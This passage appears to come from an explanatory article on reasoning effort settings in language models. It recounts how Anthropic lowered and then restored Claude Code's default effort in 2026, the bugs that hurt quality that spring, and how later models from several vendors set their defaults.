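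This harm differs from inverse scaling. The comparison is also between reasoning on and reasoning off, so it doesn't show whether moving from medium to high effort would make things worse. But the result matters for AI safety, because filters for dangerous requests have to keep false alarms rare.

### What happened when Anthropic lowered the default

If models waste many of their tokens at high effort, a developer could choose a lower default. Anthropic tried this in Claude Code, its programming agent, and later described the result in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Some users had complained that Opus 4.6 reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic changed the default from high to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

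In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Soon after the change, users began reporting that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The company added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to change, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, it reversed the decision and said it had made the wrong tradeoff. Users had said they preferred to start with a more capable setting and lower it for simple tasks.

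Two other changes made Claude Code worse that spring. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to keep replies short lowered quality on programming tasks. In one test, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored about 3% lower with the instruction. Neither change can explain complaints from the first three weeks of March, but they could explain later ones.

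User reports are also a poor measure of how much quality fell, because people who notice a problem are more likely to write than people who are pleased that the program got faster. Anthropic's tests had found only a small loss. The users and the tests could both be right if the loss was concentrated in the hardest tasks, where users would remember it but it would have little effect on the average. The company did not publish a breakdown.

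At first, the bug left the model's current reasoning intact but deleted its reasoning from earlier turns. Anthropic says Claude then became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. This is some evidence that reasoning can help later in a long session even if it adds nothing to the current answer, because the model rereads it to see why it made an earlier change. Tests with a single question and answer count all such reasoning as waste.

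Other developers now keep more of this text in the model's context. OpenAI's previous models did not receive their reasoning from earlier turns, but GPT-5.6 does by default.

Default effort levels have since moved in both directions. Anthropic raised the default for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code to xhigh, then made medium the default for Opus 5.5 when developers call the model directly. Google lowered its default from high for Gemini 3 Flash to medium for Gemini 3.5 Flash and its successors.

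A lower default effort level on a newer model may not mean a worse answer. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 at medium effort is comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high, and that Fable 5 at its lower settings often does better than earlier models at xhigh. Anthropic also recalibrates the levels between models, so the same level produces different amounts of reasoning on Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. It therefore tells customers to retest every level when they change models.
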